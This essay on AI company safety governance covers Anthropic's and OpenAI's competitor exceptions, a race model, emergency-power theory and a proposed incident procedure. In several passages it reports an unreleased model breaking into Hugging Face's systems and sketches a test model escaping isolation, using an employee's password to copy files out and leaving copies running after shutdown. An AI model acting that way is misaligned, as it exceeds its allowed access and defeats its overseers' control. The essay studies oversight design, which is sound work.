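The rewrite that lowered Anthropic's safety standard also made some of its review stricter, mainly by introducing Risk Reports. If Anthropic partly justifies a decision by arguing that rivals pose similar dangers, its report must compare its models and protections with those of its rivals, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

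Anthropic requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms. When Anthropic announced the policy, none of its models required such a review, although it was running trials. The Long-Term Benefit Trust gained its powers over outside review only in April.

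Later versions of Anthropic's policy also loosened some review requirements. In February Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each Risk Report. By July it had replaced this with a promise to seek comprehensive internal feedback, which could come from people closer to the work.

Whether stricter review can make up for a lower standard depends on what the reviewers are allowed to do. If a board can only check whether the company followed a permissive rule, it will approve most decisions that a stricter rule would have stopped. But Anthropic's directors and trustees must approve the Risk Report itself when competition plays a major role, and in principle they could refuse because the danger is too great. Their judgment therefore matters more than it did under the old rules, which left less room for it.

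GovAI's view was negative at first but became cautiously favourable. It thought Anthropic had three options. The company could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more information instead. GovAI preferred the third option, partly because it had never thought a pause likely.

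It still listed serious drawbacks. A pause would have shown governments that a company took the danger seriously, and a report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk while justifying a release will not have the same effect. Anthropic also sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. GovAI suggested requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability, an easy measure that would apply whether or not Anthropic mentioned its competitors. There is some evidence that the roadmap produces work, since Anthropic reported in April that it had met two of its goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention.

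thezvi is much more critical. Nothing in the new policy has to happen before a release, he objects, and a report published months apart from a model may come too late to affect it. He also asks who decides whether a safety argument is "strong", and presumes that Anthropic decides for itself. He worries that a company with no duty to pause will stop maintaining the practical ability to do so. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had a related worry. Without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never reach a point that sets off an alarm.

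The two assessments agree that an honest retreat is better than a secret one. They differ more on how much the retreat damaged trust. In his earlier post, thezvi collects evidence that Anthropic's employees had presented the old commitments as binding, which helped the company answer critics and recruit people worried about AI. He also quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that people need commitments precisely when circumstances are unfavourable. This is a strong objection to relaxing any rule because of a race, since companies wrote these rules knowing that they had rivals.

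### OpenAI's competitor clause

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had written an exception for competition into its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A High model makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and a Critical model could open an entirely new one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it needs them even during development, and it must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards are.

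If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, however, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It attaches four conditions:

- It must first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

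Soon after the clause was published, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it and interpreted it as allowing the release of even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one.

The conditions are stricter than a general permission to keep up with rivals. A rival must already have released a model, whereas Anthropic's 2024 exception also applied when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. The public acknowledgement would let outsiders challenge the decision. But OpenAI judges for itself whether the overall risk has increased, and it can satisfy the last condition by being only slightly safer than the most careless company. If several developers adopted the same clause, one reckless release could lead them all to lower their safeguards.

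The clause also does not help the first company to reach a given capability level. In August 2026, OpenAI stated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its coming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI could relax its requirements under the clause only if another developer had already released a comparable system with weaker safeguards.

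OpenAI was then rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As recently as May, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It is unclear whether the rewrite keeps the competitor clause. If it does, the condition on overall risk is the one most worth strengthening, because OpenAI could have the directors on its Safety and Security Committee, rather than executives, make that judgment.

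### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build a transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

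The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures enmity, or how much a team would hate to see a rival win. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by 0.4 and full enmity (e = 1). If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, the follower will choose just under 0.3 and win, because it prefers a nearly 30 per cent chance of a safe victory to losing. The leader is secure only if it lowers its own safety to 0.4, because the follower would then have to abandon safety altogether to overtake it, and would gain nothing. At that safety level, the leader wins but has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

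If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.8. The follower could still win with just under 0.4, but by losing it gets half of 0.8, which is also 0.4, so it has no reason to overtake. The chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. In general, a leader with a lead of Δ chooses

s = Δ / e,

or full safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. This supports the idea behind Anthropic's "significant lead" condition, since a company that is far enough ahead can be careful without losing.

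More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the gap between the best two tends to be smaller. The danger also depends on what the teams know. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2 and e = 1, averaged over the teams' possible capabilities.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 60% |
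| Everyone's capability | 42% | 61% |

Ignorance helps because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to take extra risks, and one that doesn't know the race is close has less reason to fear being overtaken. The paper concludes that information increases the danger, a result it describes as surprising. But the danger isn't always greater when teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each also knows the other's.

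The model can also be used to test the claim that it is useless for one company to hold back. If the leader with a lead of 0.4 publicly commits to full safety whatever happens, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.6. It has no reason to go lower, since it doesn't want a disaster either. The leader then loses, and the chance of disaster is about 40 per cent. That is lower than the 60 per cent chance in a race with full enmity, but twice the 20 per cent chance in a race with enmity of 0.5.

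So the model supports Anthropic's argument in one case and contradicts it in the other. The result also depends on the follower caring about safety once it can win without cutting corners. If the follower always chooses a safety level of 0, the leader can win with a safety level of 0.4, and stepping aside would turn a 60 per cent chance of disaster into a certainty. A real company would have to judge whether its rivals would respond to its restraint by taking more care or carry on as before.

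There is a little evidence that rivals respond to what one developer does. GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework since 2023. This counts against treating rivals' behaviour as fixed, but it is weak evidence about what they would do if Anthropic paused, because copying a document is much easier than delaying a model. The race model is also limited because it assumes one race with one winner, whereas real companies release models every few months and can change their safeguards between releases.

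### When every company thinks it is the careful one

The argument for staying in the race is meant for a careful company, but any company can use it. An executive who believes that the rivals are worse will conclude that the world is safer with their own company in the lead. If the executives of five companies all reason this way, all five will race, even though at most one of them can be the most careful, and each can cite the other four as proof that it had no choice.

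The comparison with rivals can mislead even when every company makes it honestly. Suppose the first release of a dangerous kind of model creates a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and each similar release by another company adds 1 percentage point. If five companies release one, the total risk is 14 per cent. Each can truthfully claim that it adds only 1 point to the 13 that the others create, yet the risk would be zero if all five held back. Anthropic's rules partly address this by requiring it to admit when its models pose a serious risk in absolute terms, but the admission doesn't oblige it to stop.

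Each company also judges its own lead. It knows how good its unreleased models are but has to guess about everyone else's, and Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. The duty to delay ends when the lead does, so the company has an incentive to underestimate its lead. A chief executive who tells investors that the company is far ahead could tell the board, just as sincerely, that rivals are about to catch up. A board that took the "significant lead" condition seriously would ask that it and investors be given the same estimate, and want someone with no stake in the release to check it.

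Companies also help create the pressure they cite. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios that the companies had stalled broad AI regulation for years. He blames them for the race and thinks it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. GovAI makes a gentler version of this criticism, arguing that if no company can safely act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind them all. GovAI thought Anthropic's efforts fell short of what the company's own reasoning required.

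### Slowing down together

The natural reply is that rivals should slow down together. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* takes this position, as does Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment.

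In the model, an agreement on full safety would remove the danger, and the leader would lose nothing because the most capable team would still win. But a follower that trails by 0.4 under full enmity gets nothing by keeping the agreement, and has a nearly 60 per cent chance of a safe victory if it secretly cuts its safety to just under 0.6. An agreement therefore needs a way to detect cheating and a reason for the company in second place to stay in it, such as a share of the profits or the threat of regulation.

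Inspectors who check a company's safeguards may also learn how advanced its AI models are. If rivals got that information, they could learn that the race was closer than they thought and become more willing to take risks. The model suggests that inspectors should report whether each company is keeping its promises and reveal as little as possible about who is ahead.

Some of the people whose cooperation would matter most to an industry-wide slowdown are unconvinced by the idea. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that a slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. Trump's refusal to slow AI development makes the US government less likely to enforce an agreement. Without government backing, an agreement between competitors to delay their products might also break competition law.

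The promises that companies have already broken also make a joint pause harder to agree on, because each company has to consider whether the others will still honour the agreement when that becomes difficult. thezvi argues that Anthropic's retreat weakened trust between companies and between companies and governments, and that endorsing the logic of a race encourages those who never wanted to slow down.

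Conditional promises avoid some of this risk, because a company that makes one doesn't have to stop alone. Anthropic has made a conditional promise to match careful rivals, but one holdout is enough to release the company from it. An agreement among the leading companies could start sooner if it allowed for some holdouts and set in advance how close a holdout would have to come to the companies that had stopped before they could resume.

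## Whether an emergency calls for discretion or for rules set in advance

Rivals can negotiate a slowdown over months, but in an emergency someone has to act within hours. The company has to decide beforehand whether that person will use their own judgment or follow rules that others wrote without time pressure. Constitutional lawyers have long argued about the same choice for states, and the argument revived after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US government claimed new powers to detain suspects, try them before military tribunals and expand surveillance.

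### The case for deferring to the executive

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend discretion in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that security trades off against liberty, so a government facing a new threat may have to restrict freedoms that it could allow in quieter times. They want the executive (the president and the agencies under him) to make that choice, and courts and legislatures to defer to it during the crisis.

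The Volokh Conspiracy blog post *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?* summarises Posner and Vermeule's reasons for deferring to the executive. They argue that the executive is, on average, better at national security decisions than judges or legislators, and can act faster. They accept that it will sometimes go wrong, but see little reason to expect that judges or legislators who step in will do better. Their case depends heavily on this last claim. Someone can accept that presidents make mistakes in a crisis and still think that a court with less information would make worse ones.

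The same reasoning applies well to a company. During an incident at night, the head of security can see the logs, but a director reached by phone can't. An emergency also makes delay more harmful and may lower the share of errors that reviewers catch. If that share falls far enough, review isn't worth the delay, even when the people in charge are making many mistakes.

### Two nurses and a bag of blood

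*In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009) disputes the idea that urgency favours discretion. When Holmes's daughter lay in a coma after a serious fall, two nurses rushed into her room to prepare a transfusion. One read the blood type aloud from the bag, and the other read the patient's name and blood type from her chart. Then they swapped the bag and the chart and repeated the check.

The nurses knew how dangerous delay was, but they still spent time on the protocol because people under pressure make predictable mistakes, such as freezing, panicking, fixating on one danger while missing another, and being slow to admit that something has gone wrong. Holmes concludes that urgency is the main reason for using rules in an emergency room, since staff with no time to think must rely on thinking done earlier. A team can also rehearse a rule and teach it to new members, which is much harder to do with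 one person's judgment.

Holmes doesn't expect rules to cover everything. Nurses who mechanically check every bag of blood can still improvise a treatment for an unusual injury. He also accepts that responders should drop a rule that stops them from dealing with the immediate danger. But he opposes dropping rules wholesale because the danger is great.

He also objects to picturing liberty and security as weights on a pair of scales, where every restraint on government reduces security, because some restraints make a government better at its job. Officials who have to explain a decision to an independent body, for instance, need to have a reason for it. In a Jotwell review of the article, Martin Krygier quotes an earlier book in which Holmes warned that a government without this duty "may soon have no plausible reasons for its actions". An executive who never had to justify an emergency order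 could end up in the same position.

### Whether the hospital is a fair comparison

A defender of Posner and Vermeule can reply that hospital emergencies are a special case, an objection Holmes anticipates. Emergency staff treat the same injuries repeatedly, and a question about a patient's blood type has one right answer. The terrorist threat after 2001 seemed to have no precedent, so nobody could have written a protocol for it. AI companies have a similar difficulty, because they can rehearse their response to a stolen password but not to a capability that no model has shown before.

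Holmes separates urgency from novelty. A house fire is urgent but familiar, so firefighters can follow a drill. Nuclear terrorism was a new threat, but it would last for decades, which gave officials time to consult and change their minds. For urgent dangers he recommends "first-order rules", which tell people what to do, such as always washing their hands before inserting a stent. For slower and less familiar dangers he recommends "second-order rules", which tell people how to decide. A rule to get a second opinion before major surgery, for example, can be written without foreseeing the patient's illness.

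This answer works for a race between AI companies, which may be unprecedented but lasts long enough for plenty of second opinions. The reply is stronger when a danger is both urgent and new, because no drill covers it and nobody has time to consult. Even then, a company can have a useful rule ready, which is to stop any system whose behavior nobody can explain. Engineers can follow this rule without understanding the danger, and doing so often gains enough time for a second opinion.

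A more serious weakness of the hospital comparison is that it supports having rules more than it supports letting outsiders enforce them. The nurses followed their own profession's protocol, with no judge in the room. Posner and Vermeule could accept that soldiers and intelligence officers should do the same, because their argument is against interference by courts and legislatures.

The example of the two nurses does support one kind of check, in which each nurse repeats the other's work and neither may skip the procedure because she feels sure. A company could adopt this check without asking a director to second-guess its engineers in the middle of the night. Trials of crisis checklists in medicine are better evidence of how much such procedures help than one father's story.

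The case for outside enforcement becomes stronger after the first few hours. Holmes thinks speed and secrecy may be worth their drawbacks when officials carry out a security policy, but probably not when they make one. If he is right, the executive could act alone at first but need other people's consent to continue.

### Rome, rising majorities and open rule-breaking

Some constitutions leave the use of emergency powers to the executive's discretion. Under Article 16 of the French constitution, the president decides whether a threat is serious enough to justify emergency powers and how long to keep them. Charles de Gaulle used the article in 1961 against a military uprising in Algeria, and his critics complained that he kept the powers for months after it had failed. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) considers this a poor model for dealing with terrorism. He thinks a democracy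 will survive a terrorist attack, so the greater danger is that its government will become too strong in the long run.

Ackerman takes some inspiration from the Roman Republic. In a crisis the Senate could propose that the consuls, Rome's two chief executives, appoint a dictator with vast military and police powers. A consul couldn't appoint himself, so he had a strong incentive to resist making an appointment unless the need was real. The dictator served for at most six months and could not renew the term. He also depended on the Senate for money and had no authority to start an offensive war. About ninety men held the office over three hundred years, and according to Ackerman none broke the time limit. Sulla and Caesar later took the title without the old restrictions, so the limit depended on powerful Romans being willing to respect it.

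Ackerman doesn't recommend copying Rome, because a modern country would be foolish to replace an experienced leader just as a crisis began. This objection applies less to a company, which can put a head of security in charge of an incident for three days without replacing the chief executive. A company can also copy the Roman rule that whoever declares an emergency doesn't get the extra powers.

Ackerman would let the executive act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature isn't in session. The emergency would then end unless a majority of legislators voted to continue it for two or three months. Another two months would require 60 per cent of the vote, the two months after that 70 per cent, and any further extension 80 per cent. A smaller and smaller minority could therefore end the emergency. By contrast, Israel's parliament could renew an emergency indefinitely by simple majority,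 and when Ackerman wrote, the country had been in a state of emergency since its creation.

Ackerman expects the rising thresholds to make a president cautious with emergency powers from the start, because the president will soon need 70 per cent of the vote to keep them. The thresholds also give the president a stronger motive to hide mistakes, so Ackerman wants the minority to have some control over information.

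This design relies on an opposition, which company boards usually lack. On a seven-member board, a majority is four votes, the 60 and 70 per cent thresholds both require five, and the 80 per cent threshold requires six. If the directors nearly always vote together, the higher thresholds rarely change the outcome. A company whose directors are that loyal should give the later votes to people chosen by a different person or group, such as the directors whom Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects.

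Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, worries more about what emergency powers do to ordinary law. People get used to exceptional measures, courts set precedents that outlast the crisis, and the next crisis seems to require stronger measures. Under his "extra-legal measures" model, the rules stay as they are, and an official who believes the situation requires breaking them does so openly. The official must then explain why and ask the public to ratify the decision, and may face legal consequences if the public refuses. Ackerman replies that officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue during a panic may stir up more panic to stay in power.

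Under Gross's model, a company would have no emergency exception to its safety rules. An executive who bypassed the safety committee would have to admit it and risk dismissal. This has some appeal because exceptions tend to grow, as Anthropic's did between 2023 and 2024. The weakness is that the company's own directors would judge the case, and they would probably forgive the executive if a risky release had just made the company a lot of money. The model is more useful as a backup for situations the written procedure doesn't cover, provided that executives are actually penalized when their actions aren't ratified.

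### What emergency powers have done in practice

About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, and 99 governments declared an emergency during the first wave of COVID-19. The record offers little support for giving executives more power.

Natural disasters allow a fairly clean comparison of emergency powers, because governments don't cause events such as earthquakes. Between 1990 and 2011, disasters of similar size killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property and censoring the press. The comparison covers 122 countries, with up to 1,511 annual observations, and adjusts for the number of people affected, population, income and form of government, among other things. The power to suspend rights accounts for most of the pattern. How easily a government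 could declare an emergency had no clear relation to deaths overall.

The extra powers may not have caused the deaths. If they had, one would expect more deaths where governments had activated them by declaring an emergency. The pattern was not significantly different in those cases, although the estimates are imprecise. Countries whose emergency clauses grant more power may also differ in other ways that make disasters deadlier. Even so, the figures contain no evidence that stronger powers saved lives.

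Emergencies also tend to coincide with democratic decline. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If 4 in 100 democracies would otherwise decline in a given year, that increase would make it 7 in 100. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59 per cent for the same number of countries over the same years, so the size of the estimate seems to depend on choices in the analysis.

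The lower estimate accounts for economic development and inequality, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*. The estimate can't fully separate cause from effect, because a leader who already wants to weaken democracy has a reason to declare an emergency. The 2019 version acknowledges this by comparing emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

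Governments do not always follow their own emergency rules. The data behind *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* include 853 declarations, of which 115, or about 13 per cent, were unlawful. Autocracies violated their constitutions more often than democracies. Declarations were also more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, possibly because each approval is another step that a hurried government may skip.

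Looser emergency rules don't seem to prevent rule-breaking. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that more permissive emergency provisions raised the risk of unlawful behaviour during the pandemic. Unlawful emergencies were also substantially more likely in democracies, and stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk. A company with a good safety record therefore shouldn't assume that it would follow its own rules in a crisis. It would do better to require only a few approvals that can be obtained quickly.

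Some emergency measures outlast the emergency. *Permanent Emergency* describes how the French parliament made several emergency powers permanent in 2017, just before they would have expired, including powers to restrict people's movements without a warrant and to close religious establishments. A company has no police force, so we can't use evidence about states to predict what would happen inside one. But its managers could easily keep a shortcut they found convenient during a crisis. If they skip one of the usual tests for a week and nothing goes wrong, someone will probably suggest skipping it next time.

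### An emergency procedure for a company

A company can combine these ideas in a short procedure, which it should write and rehearse before an emergency. The table gives one version.

| Question | Rule | Precedent or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a system? | Any engineer on duty, without permission | Holmes's first-order rules |
| Who declares an emergency? | A director on call, who gets no extra powers from it | The Roman consuls |
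| Who receives the extra powers? | One named person, usually the head of security | Everyone knows who is responsible |
| How long do the powers last? | 24 hours; each renewal takes more votes than the last | Ackerman's rising majorities |
| What do staff record? | Each order, its reasons, what they knew at the time and any rule they set aside | Gross's demand for openness |
| Who reviews it afterwards? | People who took no part, reporting to the board | The responders would otherwise judge themselves |

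Stopping a system and declaring an emergency should be separate powers. If an engineer had to wake a director before disconnecting a model, she might wait another ten minutes to be sure. The declaration is for more intrusive steps, such as reading restricted records, shutting down other teams' systems or hiring investigators without the usual approvals.

The grounds for declaring an emergency should be narrow. Ackerman worries that officials who have emergency powers will use them for "middling crises", and a company's managers could do the same. The procedure should require evidence that the ordinary process would be too slow to prevent serious harm, and a rival's product launch shouldn't be sufficient grounds on its own. The board could also review the number of declarations each year and ask about any sudden increase.

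Some rules should stay in force throughout an emergency. Germany's constitution, for example, forbids anyone to impair the work of its Constitutional Court even during an emergency. By analogy, a company should never suspend the body that will review the emergency, the duty to keep records, the protection of staff who report wrongdoing or the time limit on the emergency. It should also keep its ban on releasing a model without review. Nobody should be able to change the safety rules while holding emergency powers, because an executive could then remove the limits on those powers.

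### The first 72 hours

Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model that should have access only to an isolated group of computers. At 10 p.m. on a Friday, a monitoring system shows the model sending commands to a server on the public internet. The cause could be a mistake in the network settings, an employee who gave the model too much access, or a security weakness the model found and used. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a real emergency of this general kind.

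The engineer on duty stops the model, disconnects its computers and cancels every password it could have used. She deletes nothing, because investigators will need the evidence. She and a colleague then check the result, much as the two nurses checked the blood. She reads out the list of stopped copies from the system that started them, he compares it with the network's list of active machines, and then they swap roles. The lists don't match because two copies that the first system missed are still running, so they stop those too.

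At 11 p.m. the head of security asks for emergency powers, and the director on call grants them for 24 hours. The director records her reasons but gets no new powers herself. By 3 a.m. investigators have learned that the model used an employee's password to copy files to the outside server. The head of security warns the server's owner at once, without waiting for the communications department to approve the wording. She also has to decide which of the company's other systems to search first. Nobody could have written a rule for that decision in advance, and she doesn't need permission to make it.

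The powers expire at 11 p.m. on Saturday unless four of the seven directors vote to renew them. After reading the log, the directors agree to extend the powers for another day because investigators still have two internal systems to search.

Early on Sunday, the manager responsible for the model asks to restart it. Idle computers are costing $2 million a day, a rival may release a similar model next week, and he is convinced the stolen password was the only problem. The head of security may agree, but her emergency powers don't let her restart anything. The request goes to the ordinary review body, which asks for evidence that the model couldn't get out another way.

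A second renewal, on Sunday night, needs five votes and gets only three, because investigators have finished their search. The extra powers end, but the model stays off. If a careless procedure had made the shutdown an emergency measure with a 24-hour limit, the developer could restart the model when the limit ran out, whether or not anyone had found the fault.

At 10 p.m. on Monday, 72 hours after the alarm, an internal auditor who took no part in the response gives the board a first account. It covers what staff knew when they made each decision, which rules they set aside and which orders turned out unnecessary. The company also ends every temporary measure, unless someone proposes that measure to the revision body as an ordinary change to the rules. A full report follows within a month.

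If the cause had been a harmless mistake in the network settings, the company would have lost $6 million to a false alarm by leaving its computers idle for three days. The auditor should ask whether staff could have found the mistake sooner. The company should still not punish the engineer, because the next one might hesitate to act.

### Why stopping can come before review

In this example, the company stops the model before anyone reviews the decision but restarts it only after a review, because wrongly stopping the model does less damage than wrongly running it. Suppose stopping the model for a 12-hour review costs $1 million, and a dangerous model left running would do $200 million of damage. Stopping has the lower expected cost if the chance of danger is more than 0.5 per cent. An engineer doesn't need to know the exact probability to see that the chance is probably higher than that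 when a model is sending commands to an unknown server.

Restarting the model before review saves the company $1 million if the model is safe and costs the company $200 million if the model is unsafe.

A company makes money by releasing models, so its executives have a commercial reason to exaggerate an emergency that seems to justify a release, but seldom one that justifies a shutdown. A manager could still use a safety stop to damage a colleague's project, so someone should review stops soon afterwards.

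The rule has to depend on how a step affects risk, not on what people call it. Deleting a model's records, even in the name of containment, could destroy the only evidence of where copies of the model have gone. Breaking into a server that an attacker is using, in order to recover stolen files, is also risky because the server may belong to an innocent company. Both steps should wait for review.

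Shutting down a model can also be dangerous. If hospitals depended on the model and stopping it for 12 hours would do $20 million of harm, the chance of danger would have to exceed 10 per cent to justify a complete stop. The engineer might instead disconnect the model from the internet but leave the hospitals' access in place. A company should identify these cases in advance, because an engineer at 10 p.m. on a Friday can't be expected to know which customers rely on which model.

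### When the release itself is urgent

The rule is harder to apply when a release would reduce one danger and increase another. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in software that many hospitals use, at a cost of $10 million a day. An AI company has an unreleased model that can find and repair the flaw on each hospital's systems. The model could also help other attackers find new flaws. The company's ordinary review takes 14 days.

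Suppose also that releasing the model without review carries a 10 per cent chance of misuse costing $500 million, an expected loss of $50 million. A one-day review would lead to fixes that remove 60 per cent of that expected loss, and the full review would lead to fixes that remove 90 per cent. The fixes themselves would take no extra time.

| Choice | Damage during the wait | Expected loss from misuse | Total |
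|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| One-day review | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Full 14-day review | $140 million | $5 million | $145 million |

Insisting on the full review would be the worst choice, the sort of result Posner and Vermeule mean when they warn that "procedural excess can be disastrous". The one-day review is best, and it stays better than an immediate release as long as the attack costs less than $30 million a day. So the asymmetry still holds in a weaker form, since an urgent release still needs a review first, but one that can be much shorter than usual.

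The company may be able to avoid most of the dilemma. It could use the model to write a patch and give hospitals only the patch, which would need a much narrower review. If the hospitals had to use the model directly, the company could run it on its own servers, admit only named security teams and cut off anyone who misused it. Publishing the weights would permanently give up that control. Reviewers could also approve a category of defensive tools in advance, with limits on who may use them. During an attack, they would then only have to check whether the new tool fitted the category.

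If the attack cost $50 million a day, releasing the model at once would be cheaper than waiting even one day. A rule that always required review would then lead to the wrong decision. An executive who was sure of the figures could follow Gross's advice, break the rule openly, tell the board immediately and accept the consequences if the directors refused to ratify the decision. But the $50 million figure might come from the team that built the tool and wants to see it used. The executive could check it with a few phone calls to the hospitals, asking for their own estimate.

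## The case for backing internal checks with outside ones

A company can have a good emergency procedure that nobody dares to enforce. A reviewer who refuses to approve restarting a model works for the people who want it restarted. They can overrule her, move her team under another manager or dismiss her, and she knows this when she writes her opinion. Some critics conclude that an internal check will fail when it matters most unless it has support that management doesn't control.

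Helen Toner, who now heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reached this view after serving on OpenAI's board. In SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she recalls learning from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. A year later she voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, because the board no longer trusted him and wasn't getting the information it needed. Altman returned within days and Toner left.

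In November 2026 she told Decoder, a podcast from The Verge, that she would of course vote the same way again, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). Asked whether Altman was trustworthy, she replied that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on any one person being trustworthy. She therefore favours structures that involve more people and more perspectives. Her argument applies even if executives mean well. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she accepts that all the leading developers say they want to build AI the right way, but asks whether the public can trust them to do it with a competitor close behind. She told SRF that companies should disclose how they make decisions and what risks they see, and should let independent auditors check whether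 they do what they claim.

OpenAI's 2023 crisis supports only part of this. The directors already had the formal power to dismiss Altman, and they used it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts that nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. No law could have made those employees stay. Outside support might have helped earlier, by giving the directors a source of information independent of the chief executive.

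### A safety committee required by law

Law professors Fan and Nguyen want states to amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have an AI Safety Committee on its board. The committee's three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and hold management to the framework.

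One proposal is to require AI developers by law to have a safety committee, modeled on the audit, compensation and nominating committees of publicly traded companies. A public company's audit committee oversees internal audit, approves the outside auditors' work in advance and runs a procedure for complaints about the accounts, so executives have less control over the people who check their figures. The law would stop an AI developer from abolishing its safety committee when a rival caught up, and would give directors a legal duty to cite when executives pressed them to hurry.

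Under the proposal, the committee would review, recommend and audit, but it could not stop a release, so the full board could go ahead against its advice. Finding independent members may also be difficult. Fan and Nguyen describe start-up investing as a tight-knit community, yet they suggest that the investors' own trade association publish the list of candidates. American companies can also choose which state's corporate law governs them, so a developer that disliked the rule could incorporate elsewhere unless most states adopted it.

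State officials have already given a board committee at OpenAI some outside support. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions that the two attorneys general secured in the company's restructuring, including the terms that protect its Safety and Security Committee. In the group's view, the most important concession is a duty on directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in safety and security decisions. A director who resists a risky launch can cite that duty when colleagues bring up the share price. However, the terms bind only OpenAI and depend on an attorney general willing to enforce them.

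In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. A lawsuit comes after the harm, but the prospect of one may give a reviewer more leverage before any harm occurs.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and sets out four layers of control, which the National Law Review summarises:

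1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unexpectedly.
2. An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
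4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports of the internal team and the external auditor, and ensures that management acts on them.

The internal team resembles internal audit as Schuett defines it, because its reports go to directors. But *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the same team as responsible for fixing any issues. If the team tested a control it had repaired, it would be checking its own work.

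Signing the Accord was voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it carries no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. The companies agreed to deadlines later, at a 3 December meeting with members of the administration's AI task force. According to CNA, by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

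These dates are in an awkward order, since the auditors are due a month before the standards they would apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar problem with a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June. The plan is written as a list of duties, but its audits depend on earlier steps that it doesn't spell out.

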